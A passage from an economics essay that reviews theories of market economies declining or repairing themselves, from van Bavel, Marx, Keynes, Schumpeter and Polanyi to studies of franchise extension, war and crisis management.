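Several critics think van Bavel has cause and effect the wrong way round. Fynn-Paul (2018), in *Review of The Invisible Hand?*, tested the theory on medieval Catalonia. Markets in land developed there between about 1050 and 1300, and markets in capital between about 1250 and 1450. Wealth grew, then both markets and freedom declined by the end of the fifteenth century. This fits van Bavel's pattern, but Fynn-Paul finds no revolution at the start, only kings who saw that helping merchants would pay. He also argues that the decline began when good opportunities ran out, and that with little new money coming in, families who were already rich could then take over local institutions.

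Vries makes a similar argument about Holland. Once people have drained the best lakes and dug the most useful canals, later projects earn less, so a sensible investor looks elsewhere. Van Bavel himself calls the behaviour of elites at this stage logical, which makes it hard to see elites as the original cause of the decline.

Venice shows that an elite can take control during a boom. Its richest families closed the council after three centuries of rapidly growing trade, when the success of newcomers threatened them. The Dutch and Catalan cases suggest that elites can also take control, or tighten it, after growth slows.

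The choice of cases makes decline look more certain than it is. All three regions were once ahead of their neighbours, so they could only keep their lead or lose it. Utrecht University's *Western market economy has had its time* (2016), a summary of the book for the public, asserts that no market economy in history has escaped the cycle. Even if half of all market economies escaped it, three picked at random would all decline one time in eight, and van Bavel did not pick his at random. Fynn-Paul suspects that he also selected the details within each case to fit the cycle.

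A fairer test would include societies that kept land and labour out of the market. Fynn-Paul reads the book as implying that such societies would have grown more slowly but stayed free and equal for longer. Van Bavel's best example, the period in medieval Europe when guilds, village commons and other self-governing groups were strong, was fairly short. Vries adds that these groups often excluded outsiders, many of whom welcomed the market for that reason.

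### Economies that keep innovating

In van Bavel's three main cases, all from before the Industrial Revolution, people relied mostly on muscle, wind, water and wood for energy. Economies like these grew mainly by specialising, for example when one region made cloth and another grew grain, but the gains from specialising eventually run out. Vries concludes that growth in all three places would have ended even if their people had shared the wealth equally.

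When growth is slow, a rising elite share is also more likely to make everyone else poorer. Suppose that the richest tenth's share of income rises from 30 to 50 per cent over a century while the population stays the same. If total income grows by 0.2 per cent a year, the other nine-tenths end up about 13 per cent poorer. If it grows by 2 per cent a year, their income rises about fivefold. The rich gain the same advantage over everyone else in both cases, so the danger to democracy could be just as great even when the majority grows richer.

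Van Bavel extends the cycle to Britain and the United States in an epilogue of about forty pages, thirteen of them on the time since 1950. Nineteenth-century Britain fits in some ways. Average heights fell from about 1730 until the middle of the nineteenth century, a sign of worsening living conditions, and by the First World War the richest 1 per cent owned almost 70 per cent of the country's wealth. But real wages more than doubled between the 1860s and the 1920s, and the share of the richest then fell for decades. Van Bavel attributes the rise in wages mainly to organised workers and the threat of revolution. If he is right, people can interrupt the cycle in a mature market economy, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that it is nearly unstoppable.

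Utrecht University points to growing wealth inequality, election spending by the rich and bursting financial bubbles in the United States, and concludes that the end of the Western market economy is probably near. The inequality and election spending are real, and they belong to the stage at which wealth becomes power. Bubbles are a poor sign of the last stage, because the British economy kept growing for decades after British railway shares crashed in the 1840s.

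Whether a market economy ended also depends on what counts as an end. Holland's long relative decline was not a change of system, because in 1800 it still had private owners, wage labour and a stock exchange. Both Rubin and Vries point out that countries which supposedly declined are still rich. In 2014 the Netherlands ranked second in the world on a measure of human development adjusted for inequality. Iraq ranked ninetieth, but after a further nine centuries in which much else had happened there.

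None of the three early societies was a democracy in the modern sense. A few hundred Venetians could vote to make their own seats hereditary, whereas the Californian billionaires who wanted a ban on wealth taxes had to persuade millions of voters. Technical progress gives further protection against entrenched wealth, because new firms can ruin old fortunes. But Vries notes that it can also concentrate wealth, since an innovator with a temporary monopoly can now sell to the whole world and gain a correspondingly large fortune and political influence.

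## Theories that the profit system undermines itself

Van Bavel blames the decline of market economies on what rich people do with political power. Other writers have argued that the pursuit of profit weakens the system even if no elite captures the government. Some of them expected a breakdown and others a slow, fairly painless change, while Karl Polanyi described a conflict that neither side wins for good.

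### Marx's falling rate of profit

Marx held that only labour creates new value, while machinery and materials just pass on what they cost. An employer spends *c* on machinery and materials and *v* on wages. The workers produce enough new value to cover their wages and leave a surplus, *s*, which is the employer's profit. The rate of profit is therefore

*s*/(*c* + *v*).

In *Capital Vol. III*, which Friedrich Engels published in 1894 after Marx's death, Marx argued that capitalism pushes the rate of profit down. A firm that buys better machines can undercut its rivals and earn more for a while. Once the rivals have bought the same machines, prices fall, and all the firms have more capital invested per worker. If an employer spends 50 on wages and 50 on machinery and materials, a surplus of 50 is a return of 50 per cent. If machinery and materials cost 150, the same surplus is a return of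 only 25 per cent.

Owners as a group can still get richer while the rate of profit falls. In one of Marx's examples, the workforce grows from two to three million and total profit rises by half, but the capital invested triples, so the rate of profit falls from 33 to 17 per cent.

Marx knew that employers could resist the fall by getting more surplus from each worker. If machinery and materials cost 150 but wages drop to 25 and the surplus rises to 75, the rate of profit is 43 per cent instead of 25. But the surplus can't exceed 100, which is all the new value the workers add. Once machinery and materials cost 1,000, the rate can't exceed 10 per cent even if everybody works for nothing.

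The weak point in Marx's argument for a falling rate of profit is its assumption that capital per worker keeps getting more expensive. Technical progress makes machines cheaper, so employers can give workers more and better equipment without investing more capital. Marx counted this among the forces that slow the fall in the rate of profit, but he didn't prove that it could never stop the fall.

### Okishio's theorem

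In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio raised the more basic problem that firms adopt new methods only if they expect to gain. Suppose a farm uses 0.4 tonnes of corn as seed and pays its workers 0.4 tonnes to grow one tonne. Its profit is 0.2 tonnes on an outlay of 0.8, or 25 per cent. A new method grows the same amount with 0.6 tonnes of seed, but needs so little labour that wages come to 0.15 tonnes at the old rate of pay. Seed now makes up far more of the outlay, as Marx expected, but the total outlay has fallen to 0.75 tonnes, so the rate of profit has risen to 33 per cent.

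With many industries the result is less obvious, because one industry's new method changes the prices that others pay. Bowles (1981), in *Technical change and the profit rate*, gives a short proof using a hypothetical, wasteful version of the new method that costs exactly as much as the old one. If firms switched to this version, no price would have to change, and the general rate of profit would stay the same. The real method uses less of some input than the wasteful version, so the general rate must rise, or at least not fall if the product is a luxury that neither firms nor workers buy.

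The proof assumes that real wages stay fixed, but they have risen enormously since Marx's time. Bowles warns that the proof doesn't disprove a falling rate of profit. *Marx after Okishio* (Basu and Orellana, 2022) shows that a cost-cutting invention can lower the rate of profit if workers win enough of the gains to keep the ratio of surplus to wages constant. In the farm example, workers originally received two-thirds of the corn left after replacing the seed. If they still get two-thirds under the new method, their hourly pay rises by 78 per cent and the rate of profit falls to about 15 per cent. The fall Marx predicted is therefore possible, but in this version it happens because workers are getting much better off, which makes a revolt by impoverished workers less likely.

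Freeman (1998), in *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem*, objects that Okishio ignored how prices change over time. A farmer who buys seed when corn is expensive and sells the harvest when it is cheap earns less than the theorem implies. This loss is real, but the next farmer buys seed at the lower price, so the effect can hold profits down permanently only if prices keep falling.

### What profit rates have done

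In *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019* (2021), Basu, Huato and colleagues estimate that the world rate of profit fell from 14 or 15 per cent in the early 1960s to about 12 per cent in the early 1980s. Since then it has fallen by only about 0.09 per cent of its value each year. At that pace, a rate of 12 per cent would be about 11 per cent after a century. In 25 mostly rich countries with complete data, the decline was faster, and at their pace a rate of 12 per cent would fall to a little under 9 per cent over the same period.

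The rate of profit fell for a reason close to the one Marx described. Profits took a growing share of income over the whole period, but output per unit of capital fell by more than that share rose. Karambakhsh (2024), in *Analysing the world rate of profit*, also finds a decline across 32 countries and under four definitions of profit, and likewise rules out high wages as the reason.

Longer records look less like a steady fall. *Technology and distribution in managerial capitalism* (Duménil and Lévy, 2016) divides American history since 1870 into five periods.

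| Period | Average yearly change in the American rate of profit |
|---|---|
| 1870–1910 | −1.5 per cent |
| 1910–1963 | +1.4 per cent |
| 1963–1986 | −1.8 per cent |
| 1986–2004 | +0.7 per cent |
| 2004–2014 | −0.1 per cent |

Overall, the profit rate was about a seventh lower in 2014 than in 1870. Duménil and Lévy link the half-century of rising profitability after 1910 to the spread of professional managers, who reorganised firms so that they got more output from their capital. A forecast made in 1910 by extending the previous forty years' trend would have missed this rise.

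Maito (2014), in *The historical transience of capital*, finds a much clearer fall in the rate of profit in six leading economies since 1869, interrupted by partial recoveries. The average rate rose from 16 per cent in 1932 to 27 per cent in 1943, but only from 11 per cent in 1982 to 15 per cent in 2007. Part of the fall may reflect poorer countries catching up, because the group includes Japan, where Maito thinks the fall was unusually steep. Reis (2025), in *The Four R-stars*, uses American data back to the 1920s and British data back to 1856, and finds it hard to reject the view that the return on private capital has been roughly constant.

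Marx expected repeated crises, which he called "momentary and forcible solutions" in *Capital Vol. III Part III*. If a crash lets the surviving firms buy 150 worth of machinery and materials for 50, the rate of profit in the original example rises from 25 per cent back to 50. The full theory of breakdown based on a falling rate of profit came from later Marxists, such as Henryk Grossmann.

If the rate of profit stayed level for a century or more while capital per worker kept growing, that would be strong evidence against Marx's law. Reis's series appears to show this pattern, while Maito's shows a decline. Even if Maito is right, a rate can fall forever without reaching zero, and nobody has established how low it would have to go before investors stopped investing. The evidence is compatible with Marx's account of why profitability sometimes falls for decades, but gives little support to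 the prediction of collapse.

### Keynes and the end of income from ownership

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the British economist John Maynard Keynes welcomed the prospect of a falling return on capital. He thought that capital earns more than it costs only because it is scarce. People can always build more machines, whereas the supply of land is naturally limited. If a government kept investment high enough for full employment, capital would become so plentiful that another machine would earn barely enough to cover wear and tear, risk, and skilled management.

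Interest would then fall towards zero, and people could no longer live off ownership alone. They could save for retirement, but their savings wouldn't grow. Keynes gave the example of the poet Alexander Pope's father, who retired to his villa with a chest of gold coins and paid his household bills from it. Keynes guessed that a well-run country with modern technology and a slowly growing population could reach this point within a single generation.

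He called this the "euthanasia of the rentier", a rentier being someone who lives on income from property, and expected it to happen gradually, without a revolution. Entrepreneurs would still own firms and profit by taking risks and judging opportunities well, so the change would count as reform, even though it would remove much of the advantage of being rich.

Keynes didn't think markets alone would keep investment high enough to prevent unemployment. He estimated that the costs of arranging loans and uncertainty about future rates might keep long-term interest rates above 2 or 2.5 per cent. If new machines earned less than that, firms would stop buying them while households went on trying to save. Spending would fall and unemployment would rise until the country was too poor to save anything. To avoid this, he wanted the state to take broad responsibility for total investment.

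Safe interest rates have since fallen, much as he hoped. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r*, estimates that the underlying safe rate in rich countries, after inflation, fell from about 5 per cent in 1970 to between 0 and 1.2 per cent in 2025, while wealth nearly doubled relative to yearly output. Slower growth and longer retirements explain much of the fall. Rich people also save more of their income, so rising inequality tends to lower the rate. Rachel cites estimates that it did so by around 1 percentage point over thirty years.

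But returns on riskier capital have stayed about the same. Reis finds that the return on American business capital hardly changed between 1995 and 2019, while the yield on government bonds fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. *Why Have Interest Rates Fallen Far Below the Return on Capital* (Marx, Mojon and Velde, 2019) describes the same divergence since the 1980s. *The Rate of Return on Everything, 1870–2015* (Jordà, Knoll and colleagues, 2017) covers returns in 16 rich countries. After inflation, the average annual returns were 7 per cent for shares, 8 per cent for housing and 2.5 per cent for government bonds (*Long-Term Real Rates of Return*).

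A million pounds earns about £6,000 a year at Rachel's central estimate of the safe rate, and £70,000 at the historical average return on shares. Some of the difference is a reward for risk, which Keynes expected to survive. But the owner of a fund that holds every large company needs no skill, and has earned very high returns from owning shares.

If business capital still earned a high return after a long period of abundant investment, that would be strong evidence against the theory. That test hasn't really taken place. Reis shows that American investment was slightly below its usual share of output for most of the period from 1995 to 2019, while government bonds and housing grew relative to other capital. So much of the extra wealth was not in the machines and factories that Keynes wanted to make plentiful. Safe interest rates may also not stay low, since Rachel calculates that a growth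 boom driven by artificial intelligence could raise them by about 1 percentage point.

### Schumpeter's decline through success

Schumpeter thought capitalism's achievements, rather than its economic problems, would bring it to an end. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), he described capitalism as a process of "creative destruction", in which entrepreneurs introduce products and methods that ruin older firms. He expected large companies to become so good at innovating that they no longer needed entrepreneurs. Teams of salaried specialists would produce inventions to order, and a manager could run the process much as a civil servant runs a department.

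Schumpeter thought this would weaken capitalism's political support. Big companies drive out small ones, which removes thousands of owners who would have fought to defend private property. A shareholder who owns a tiny fraction of a distant company is much less attached to it than a baker is to her own shop. People under capitalism also learn to question inherited authority, and he expected them to eventually question private property too. Capitalist wealth also pays for the education of many intellectuals, some of whom can't find work they consider good enough and lead the attack on the system.

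Schumpeter expected this to end in socialism, probably by small steps and perhaps by democratic vote. Events in the mid-twentieth century seemed to support him. Many of the most important inventions came from corporate laboratories such as Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947. Several European governments also took over major industries.

The theory fits later decades much less well. Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google and Nvidia started as small new firms between 1975 and 1998, and most overtook companies with far larger research budgets. Their founders became celebrities, which would be surprising in a society that no longer had any use for entrepreneurs. Governments from Britain to New Zealand sold state industries in the 1980s.

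Some evidence still supports Joseph Schumpeter's prediction that innovation would become routine work for large companies. New firms fell from about 13 per cent of American firms around 1980 to about 8 per cent in the 2010s. Large companies also buy many promising rivals early, as Facebook did with Instagram in 2012. Start-ups could therefore still end up serving as outside laboratories for a few giant companies.

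Schumpeter's political argument has held up less well than his economic one. He expected people to stop defending property as ownership became more remote, but the spread of home ownership and pension savings gave millions of people property to protect. In California, most voters rejected a tax that only billionaires would have paid. If new firms keep displacing old ones and voters keep choosing private ownership, the theory is wrong. However, Schumpeter called a century a "short run" in these matters, so his prediction could still come true.

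### Polanyi's protective movements

The Hungarian economic historian Karl Polanyi watched markets and democracies fail together between the world wars. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argued that a full market economy has to treat labour, land and money as if people produced them for sale, although labour is human life, land is nature, and money is a token that banks and governments create. Workers still have to eat when no one will hire them, so labour can't be discarded like unsold bread.

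When wages, rents or credit swing freely, people demand protection. Workers form unions, farmers ask for tariffs, and businesses want a central bank to prevent panics. Polanyi called the result a "double movement", in which the market expands and society pushes back. He stressed that the resistance came from every class and often from people with no objection to capitalism. Victorian politicians who believed in free markets still voted for factory inspectors and public health laws.

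Protection can make the next crisis worse, because it stops the market from adjusting and puts nothing else in its place. In 1925 Britain fixed the pound to gold at its pre-war value, which made British exports roughly 10 per cent too expensive. Employers needed to cut wages to correct this, but unions resisted, and a dispute over miners' pay led to a general strike in 1926. Britain endured high unemployment until it left the gold standard in 1931.

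Polanyi thought that such deadlocks could end in very different ways. During the Depression, American voters chose Franklin Roosevelt, whose New Deal brought public jobs, pensions and stronger unions. In Germany, the Nazi vote rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932. Hardship led voters to seek protection, but a country's institutions strongly influenced whom they turned to for it. De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013) compared elections across many countries in this period and found that the far right gained most where the slump was prolonged and democracy was young.

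More recent American politics shows a similar pattern. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied districts that lost industry to Chinese imports. Majority-white districts became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while majority-minority districts became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Polanyi would have expected the same shock to push voters in opposite directions.

Polanyi's theory is hard to test because almost any law can count as protection, and deregulation can be explained by saying that the counter-movement is still to come. A stricter version predicts that the places most exposed to market shocks will demand the most protection, and a consistent failure to find this would count against it. Polanyi's history is also open to challenge, because he thought that economies built on markets in land and labour were new in the nineteenth century, but van Bavel describes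 such economies centuries earlier.

Polanyi hoped for democratic socialism, but his mechanism implies recurring conflict more than a final collapse. It also threatens democracy more directly than it threatens profit. Under Hitler, most German firms stayed privately owned and many did well, while their workers lost their unions and the right to vote in free elections.

### Whether profit needs endless growth

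A newer argument is environmental. If a profit-based economy has to grow to survive, and a finite planet can't support endless growth, the system must eventually break down. The argument holds only if both premises are true.

Some critics think that interest makes growth necessary. Suppose a bank has lent 1,000 at 5 per cent, and that this loan created all the money in circulation. Borrowers can pay the 50 a year in interest without anyone taking out new loans if the bank spends it on wages and dividends and the recipients spend it in turn, because the borrowers can then earn it back. But if the bank keeps 10 of the 50 each year, the money in circulation shrinks by 10 a year unless somebody borrows more. The Swiss economist Mathias Binswanger has argued that banks must always keep some of the interest to build up their own capital, and that the economy therefore has to grow.

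Jackson and Victor (2015) tested whether credit and interest force an economy to grow, using a computer model that treats every debt as somebody else's asset. The model includes households, firms, a government, and banks that create money by lending at interest. They found that neither credit nor interest forced the model economy to grow. It could stay the same size indefinitely, even when they made the banks hold capital against their loans, and it could move from growth to a stationary state without crashing.

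Later work mostly supports them, with conditions. Richters and Siemoneit (2017) compared several such models and found that the outcome depends on saving. If yearly output is 100, profits are 20 and owners spend only 15 of them, firms are left with 5 of unsold output unless somebody invests or borrows the 5 that owners saved. In an economy without growth, owners as a group therefore have to spend everything their wealth earns. Blanchet's results show that rich Americans today do not. An economy without growth would probably have to tax them heavily or persuade them to spend much more.

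Barrett (2018) asked whether an economy without growth would be more prone to crises. In his model, economies with and without growth could both be stable if firms didn't change their debts too quickly. Without growth, workers received a larger share of income, but employment fell sharply more often.

Labour-saving technology may put more pressure on an economy to grow than interest does. If each worker produces 2 per cent more every year and total output stays the same, the work available halves in about 35 years. People could share the remaining work by cutting a 40-hour week to 20 hours; otherwise, half of them would lose their jobs. Richters and Siemoneit argued in a 2019 paper that competition forces firms to adopt such technology, and that governments then promote growth to avoid mass unemployment. This need for growth is political, and shorter working hours could in principle remove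 it.

If a profit-based economy worked normally for decades without growing, that would be good evidence that such economies don't need growth. Italy comes fairly close, since its output per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000. Italian firms kept hiring and investing throughout, although unemployment was often high and public debt rose. Italy is an imperfect test, because its firms could also sell to countries that were growing.

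The ecological half of the argument concerns the use of physical resources, which needn't grow as fast as output. Britain's greenhouse gas emissions have roughly halved since 1990 while its economy has grown by about 80 per cent, though the fall is smaller if the figures include emissions from making imported goods. But the world's yearly extraction of materials has more than tripled since 1970. If extraction continued to rise with output despite serious attempts to limit it, the case for a coming breakdown would be much stronger.

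The American economist Herman Daly proposed limiting resource use directly. As Giandomenico Scarpelli explains in the Real-World Economics Review (2025), Daly wanted to keep the population and the stock of physical goods constant, while using as little material and energy as possible to maintain them. The government would cap how much of each basic resource people could extract each year and auction the extraction rights, which buyers could resell. This would make resources more expensive, giving firms a reason to waste less and recycle more. The auction revenue could replace taxes on low wages.

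Daly's auctions would reform the profit system while keeping market prices and private firms, although he also wanted limits on inequality that could reduce the largest fortunes considerably. Firms could still grow by making better use of the same materials. Scarpelli long doubted that anyone could measure a constant stock of things as different as tables and buildings. A government could start without solving that problem by capping the extraction of one resource at a time.

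## How reform, war and crisis management have kept the system going

People who predict that profit-based economies will destroy themselves tend to underestimate governments' ability to repair them. When threatened by revolt or a banking collapse, governments have often changed taxes, voting rules or bank regulation while leaving most firms in private hands. Some scholars think fear alone can bring about such changes, while others think it usually takes a major war or another disaster.

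### Why an elite would give away the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) tried to explain why European elites let poorer men vote, even though the new voters could tax them. In their model, a rich minority governs a poor majority that is usually too disorganised to revolt. Occasionally, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war, a revolution would succeed, though it would destroy part of the economy. The rich can respond by paying transfers until the danger passes, or by extending the vote, which they can't take back.

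Suppose four-fifths of the people are poor and earn 10 a year, while the rest earn 60. Under democracy, the highest tax that people wouldn't evade, shared out equally, would raise a poor person's income to 14. A revolution that destroyed half the economy and divided the rest among the poor would leave each of them with 12.5. The poor would therefore prefer democracy to revolution, and revolution to the way things are.

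The rich could pay the full transfer of 4 straight away, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. Suppose people value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. If revolt is possible in only one year in ten, elite rule with these transfers is worth a steady income of about 10.8 to the poor, which is less than they expect from revolt, so they revolt. If revolt is possible in eight years out of ten, the same arrangement is worth about 13.3, and they accept it. When threats are rare, only giving the poor the vote prevents revolt, because it lets them keep setting taxes after the threat has passed.

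A strong workers' movement may therefore be less likely to win the vote, because it can secure continued transfers without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s, but full parliamentary democracy came only in 1919. Germany doesn't fit the argument neatly, because men over 25 could already vote in national elections from 1871. Acemoglu and Robinson give this little weight, since parliament couldn't appoint ministers and landlords controlled voting in the countryside.

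They later corrected their main result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). One problem with the original is that the poor might expect to get the vote the next time they threaten revolt. If threats come in one year in five, that expectation plus full transfers now is worth about 13 to the poor in the example, more than a revolution. The elite is then tempted to pay now and put off the vote, but if it always did so, the poor would stop expecting reform. A serious threat therefore needn't bring the vote at once. The original model also made democracy all or nothing, whereas *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a matter of degree, which is closer to how Britain reformed.

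### Revolutions abroad and votes at home

Riots came before the British reforms of 1832 and 1867, but one of Acemoglu and Robinson's best-known pieces of evidence is weak. They quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as wanting "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, shows that their quotation combines remarks from two occasions. He argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a sweeping change to the electoral system, such as universal suffrage, rather than an uprising. But Grey said in the same speech that restoring public confidence in Parliament was essential to the country's safety, so he may also have had unrest in mind.

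Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested whether fear of revolution led governments to extend the vote in 12 Western European countries between 1820 and 1938. They couldn't measure fear directly, so they used revolutions in other countries as a proxy, on the theory that news of an uprising abroad would alarm rulers and encourage protesters at home. Each additional major revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of nearly 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote. It also raised the odds of a suffrage reform that year by 75 per cent, so a 3 per cent chance of reform would rise to about 5 per cent.

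Aidt and Jensen found that revolutions had a stronger effect on countries nearby, which makes it less likely that something else, such as the spread of liberal ideas, caused both the revolutions and the reforms. The link was about as strong without the years after 1913, so it doesn't depend on the upheavals around the First World War. When they allowed for anything that affected all countries in the same year, the estimate was slightly smaller and much less certain. Overall, the results are fairly good evidence that fear contributed to reform, though revolutions abroad may also have worked by giving reformers within the elite a better argument.

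Fear of revolution explains only some extensions of the vote. *Conquered or Granted?* (Przeworski, 2009) used worldwide data and found that poorer men generally gained the vote in response to revolutionary threats, whereas women gained it when parties expected to benefit at elections.

Aidt and Jensen also found that threats led to less suffrage reform in more unequal countries, although their inequality figures cover only some of the sample. Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies the opposite, because greater inequality makes revolution more attractive and transfers less likely to prevent it. But the elite in their model can't use force. Aidt and Jensen's version allows for repression, which benefits the rich most when democracy would cost them a lot. If Aidt and Jensen are right, elites are least likely to share power where wealth is most concentrated.

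The vote's effect on inequality is also unclear. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates that the Gini coefficient of incomes in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901, soon after the reforms of 1867 and 1884. Historians dispute these figures, and the fall came before Britain introduced state pensions and unemployment insurance. Expanded schooling may explain some of the fall. *Democratization and the Size of Government* finds that Western European governments spent more per person as more people gained the vote, but the link with tax revenue was less simple and may not have been causal.

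### Whether it takes a war

The Austrian historian Walter Scheidel thinks peaceful reform has rarely reduced inequality by much. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), he argues that nearly all the large reductions in recorded history came from four kinds of disaster: wars that mobilise whole societies, violent revolutions, the collapse of states, and deadly epidemics such as the Black Death.

Japan is one of his clearest examples. The richest 1 per cent's share of income fell from about 20 per cent in 1938 to about 6 per cent in 1945. The wartime government had limited dividends and rents, while inflation and bombing destroyed much of what the rich owned. The American occupation then broke up the great family-owned business groups and made landlords sell most of their land to tenants. Japan remained a profit-based economy despite this enormous loss of wealth at the top, and it grew very quickly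 for the next quarter of a century.

American political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found a similar pattern in taxes on the rich. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), they compared 20 countries over two centuries and concluded that neither democracy nor high inequality was enough to produce heavy taxes on the rich. Britain's top rate of income tax was still below 10 per cent in 1914, three decades after most men had gained the vote. Top rates then rose much more in countries that fought the First World War with mass armies than in countries that stayed out.

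They attribute this to people's sense of fairness. When a government conscripts poor men to fight while factory owners profit from war contracts, voters and politicians can argue that the rich should make a matching sacrifice. On this account, modern wars fought by small professional forces with expensive equipment won't have the same effect, so the conditions that produced the high taxes of the twentieth century may not return.

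The American record only partly supports the view that war causes high taxes. The top income tax rate rose from 7 per cent before the First World War to 77 per cent in 1918, but Congress had cut it to 25 per cent by 1925. Congress then responded to the Depression by raising the rate in peacetime, to 63 per cent in 1932 and 79 per cent in 1936. War can raise taxes quickly, but so can a depression, and whether they stay high depends on later politics.

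Scheidel's argument is harder to apply to neutral countries. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of both world wars. The share of income going to the richest Swedes fell steeply over the following decades, while the distribution of wealth in Switzerland changed much less. Scheidel replies that the wars affected Sweden too, because it had to arm itself and its politicians feared invasion and revolution. But Switzerland also called up a large part of its male population, so mobilisation alone can't explain the difference. Sweden's strong unions and long-governing Social Democrats probably explain much of it.

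Waldenström's findings also support this. He attributes most of the fall in the rich's share of wealth to ordinary families buying homes and saving for retirement. Those changes took decades of peace. The evidence supports Scheidel's argument better for sudden falls in inequality than for slow ones.

Fear and violence are also hard to separate. Aidt and Jensen found that being at war raised the share of men who could vote by 3.2 to 4.3 percentage points, but had no clear effect on when reforms happened. Many of the peaceful reforms they studied followed bloodshed in another country. Sweden became fully democratic in 1918 without a revolution, but its conservatives had just watched the Russian and German monarchies fall.

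### A long record of failed predictions

Ova's *Crisis without Collapse* makes the broadest recent case that repair keeps capitalism alive. Ova lists claims from 1848 to 2023 that capitalism was in its terminal crisis, and finds that the economy recovered each time, usually with more rules than before. The 1987 stock market crash, for example, led exchanges to introduce automatic trading halts, and the 2008 crisis led to regular stress tests for banks. He also finds no sign that crises are getting longer. The American slump that began in 1873 lasted 65 months, the one that began in 1929 lasted 43, and the one in 2020 lasted two.

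This record of surviving fifteen crises is much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Even if each crisis had an 18 per cent chance of ending the system, the system would survive all fifteen about one time in twenty, so Ova accepts that the record can't rule out a risk that high. If the chance were 5 per cent, the system would survive all fifteen almost half the time, but it would still be more likely than not to end during the next fifteen.

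Ova also chose the episodes by hand. Some, such as the 1987 crash, never came close to destroying the economy, and including these mild episodes makes the record of survival look more impressive.

The count also depends on treating the world as a single economy. One of the episodes is the First World War, during which Russia had a revolution that led to more than sixty years of central planning. Ova doesn't count this as the end of capitalism, because Soviet planning didn't last a century, as his test requires. If he counted each country separately and required a new system to last only a lifetime, the number of collapses would be at least one rather than zero.

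### Learning from the last crisis

Ova therefore relies mainly on the argument that governments learn. He assumes that each time a familiar kind of crisis returns, the chance that it destroys the system falls by at least a fixed proportion. For example, if the first banking panic had a 5 per cent chance of destroying the system and each later one had half the chance of the one before, the total risk from an endless series of panics would be no more than 10 per cent.

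His main evidence is how long the American government took to protect depositors in three banking crises.

| Crisis | Counted from | Counted to | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930–33 | Failure of the Bank of United States | National bank holiday | 816 |
| 2008 | Failure of Lehman Brothers | Emergency law that raised the limit on deposit insurance | 18 |
| 2023 | Closure of Silicon Valley Bank | Protection of all deposits at two failed banks, and emergency loans for others | 2 |

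The government clearly got faster, but these are three different kinds of action, and none guaranteed every deposit in the country. The bank holiday of March 1933 only closed the banks temporarily. Congress created federal deposit insurance that June, 918 days after the first failure on Ova's count. Ova points out that such insurance had not been invented in 1930, and that money now leaves a failing bank much faster, so governments have to act sooner.

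The fall in losses is better evidence of learning. About nine thousand American banks suspended business between 1930 and 1933, and depositors lost around $1.3 billion, whereas nobody lost a deposit in 2023. But rich countries have had more banking crises since 1973 than in the decades just after the Second World War. The overall danger depends on how often crises happen and how much damage each can do, and Ova hasn't calculated it.

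Faster rescues may cause some later crises. Bankers who expect the government to protect their creditors can borrow cheaply and take bigger risks. This is the soft budget constraint that Kornai described in socialist firms. Ova lists its spread through the financial system among the things that could prove him wrong.

Lessons from past crises also help less against a new kind of shock. Ova notes that in 2020 governments adapted tools from 2008 to the pandemic within weeks. He assumes such lessons will keep carrying over, and calls this his strongest bet. He worries most about climate change, because a collapsing ice sheet or a failing monsoon might do its damage before anyone could learn from it, and no central bank can reverse either.

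### How long a chance to revolt lasts

Ova agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson that chances to revolt are brief, and tries to work out how long they last. He assumes that people judge their income against what they are used to. After a sudden fall, they see their lower income as a loss, and because each further loss hurts less than the one before, they become more willing to risk what they have left. This willingness fades as they slowly get used to being poorer.

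The length of this window is

*h* × log₂(*Δ*/*ε*),

where *h* is the time people take to get used to half of a loss, *Δ* is the size of the loss, and *ε* is the smallest loss that would make them willing to revolt. Studies of how happiness responds to income suggest that *h* is between about 1.4 and 3.1 years. If the loss is eight times the minimum, the window lasts for three of these periods, or roughly four to nine years. A slow decline may never open a window, because people get used to each small loss before the next one comes.

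The factor of eight is an assumption, and nobody has measured the minimum. If the loss were only twice the minimum, the window would last between one and a half and three years. It is also uncertain whether people get used to the idea of living under a bad government as quickly as they get used to a pay cut. Ova points out that the revolutions of 1789, 1917, 1979 and 1989 all came within about five years of a sudden shock, but he admits he hasn't counted the shocks that weren't followed by a revolution.

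Ova estimates that people are ready to revolt about a fifth of the time, if a large enough shock comes once every 25 years and its effects last six years. He thinks they usually don't revolt because they can't coordinate. People in a city square can see how many others have come, but someone scrolling through a personalised feed can't tell who else is seeing the same thing. The evidence is mixed. Researchers found that the spread of social media increased protest in Russia, and in September 2025 young Nepalis who had organised largely online brought down their government within two days.

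The other obstacle to revolution in Ova's theory is redistribution, which elites increase just enough to prevent an uprising. Finland's taxes and benefits reduce inequality far more than American ones do, so governments clearly have a lot of room to redistribute. But this doesn't show that fear of revolution determines how much they do. If it did, rich Finns would face a far greater threat of revolution than rich Americans. That may have been true when Finland had recently fought a civil war and bordered the Soviet Union, but it is hard to believe now. Elections and strong unions are a more likely explanation.

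According to Ova's theorem, there is zero chance that anything will permanently replace the price mechanism. Ova derives this result from his assumptions about why planning fails, not from the record of crises. The theorem does not determine who will own the firms.

### Whether repair removes the pressure for deeper change

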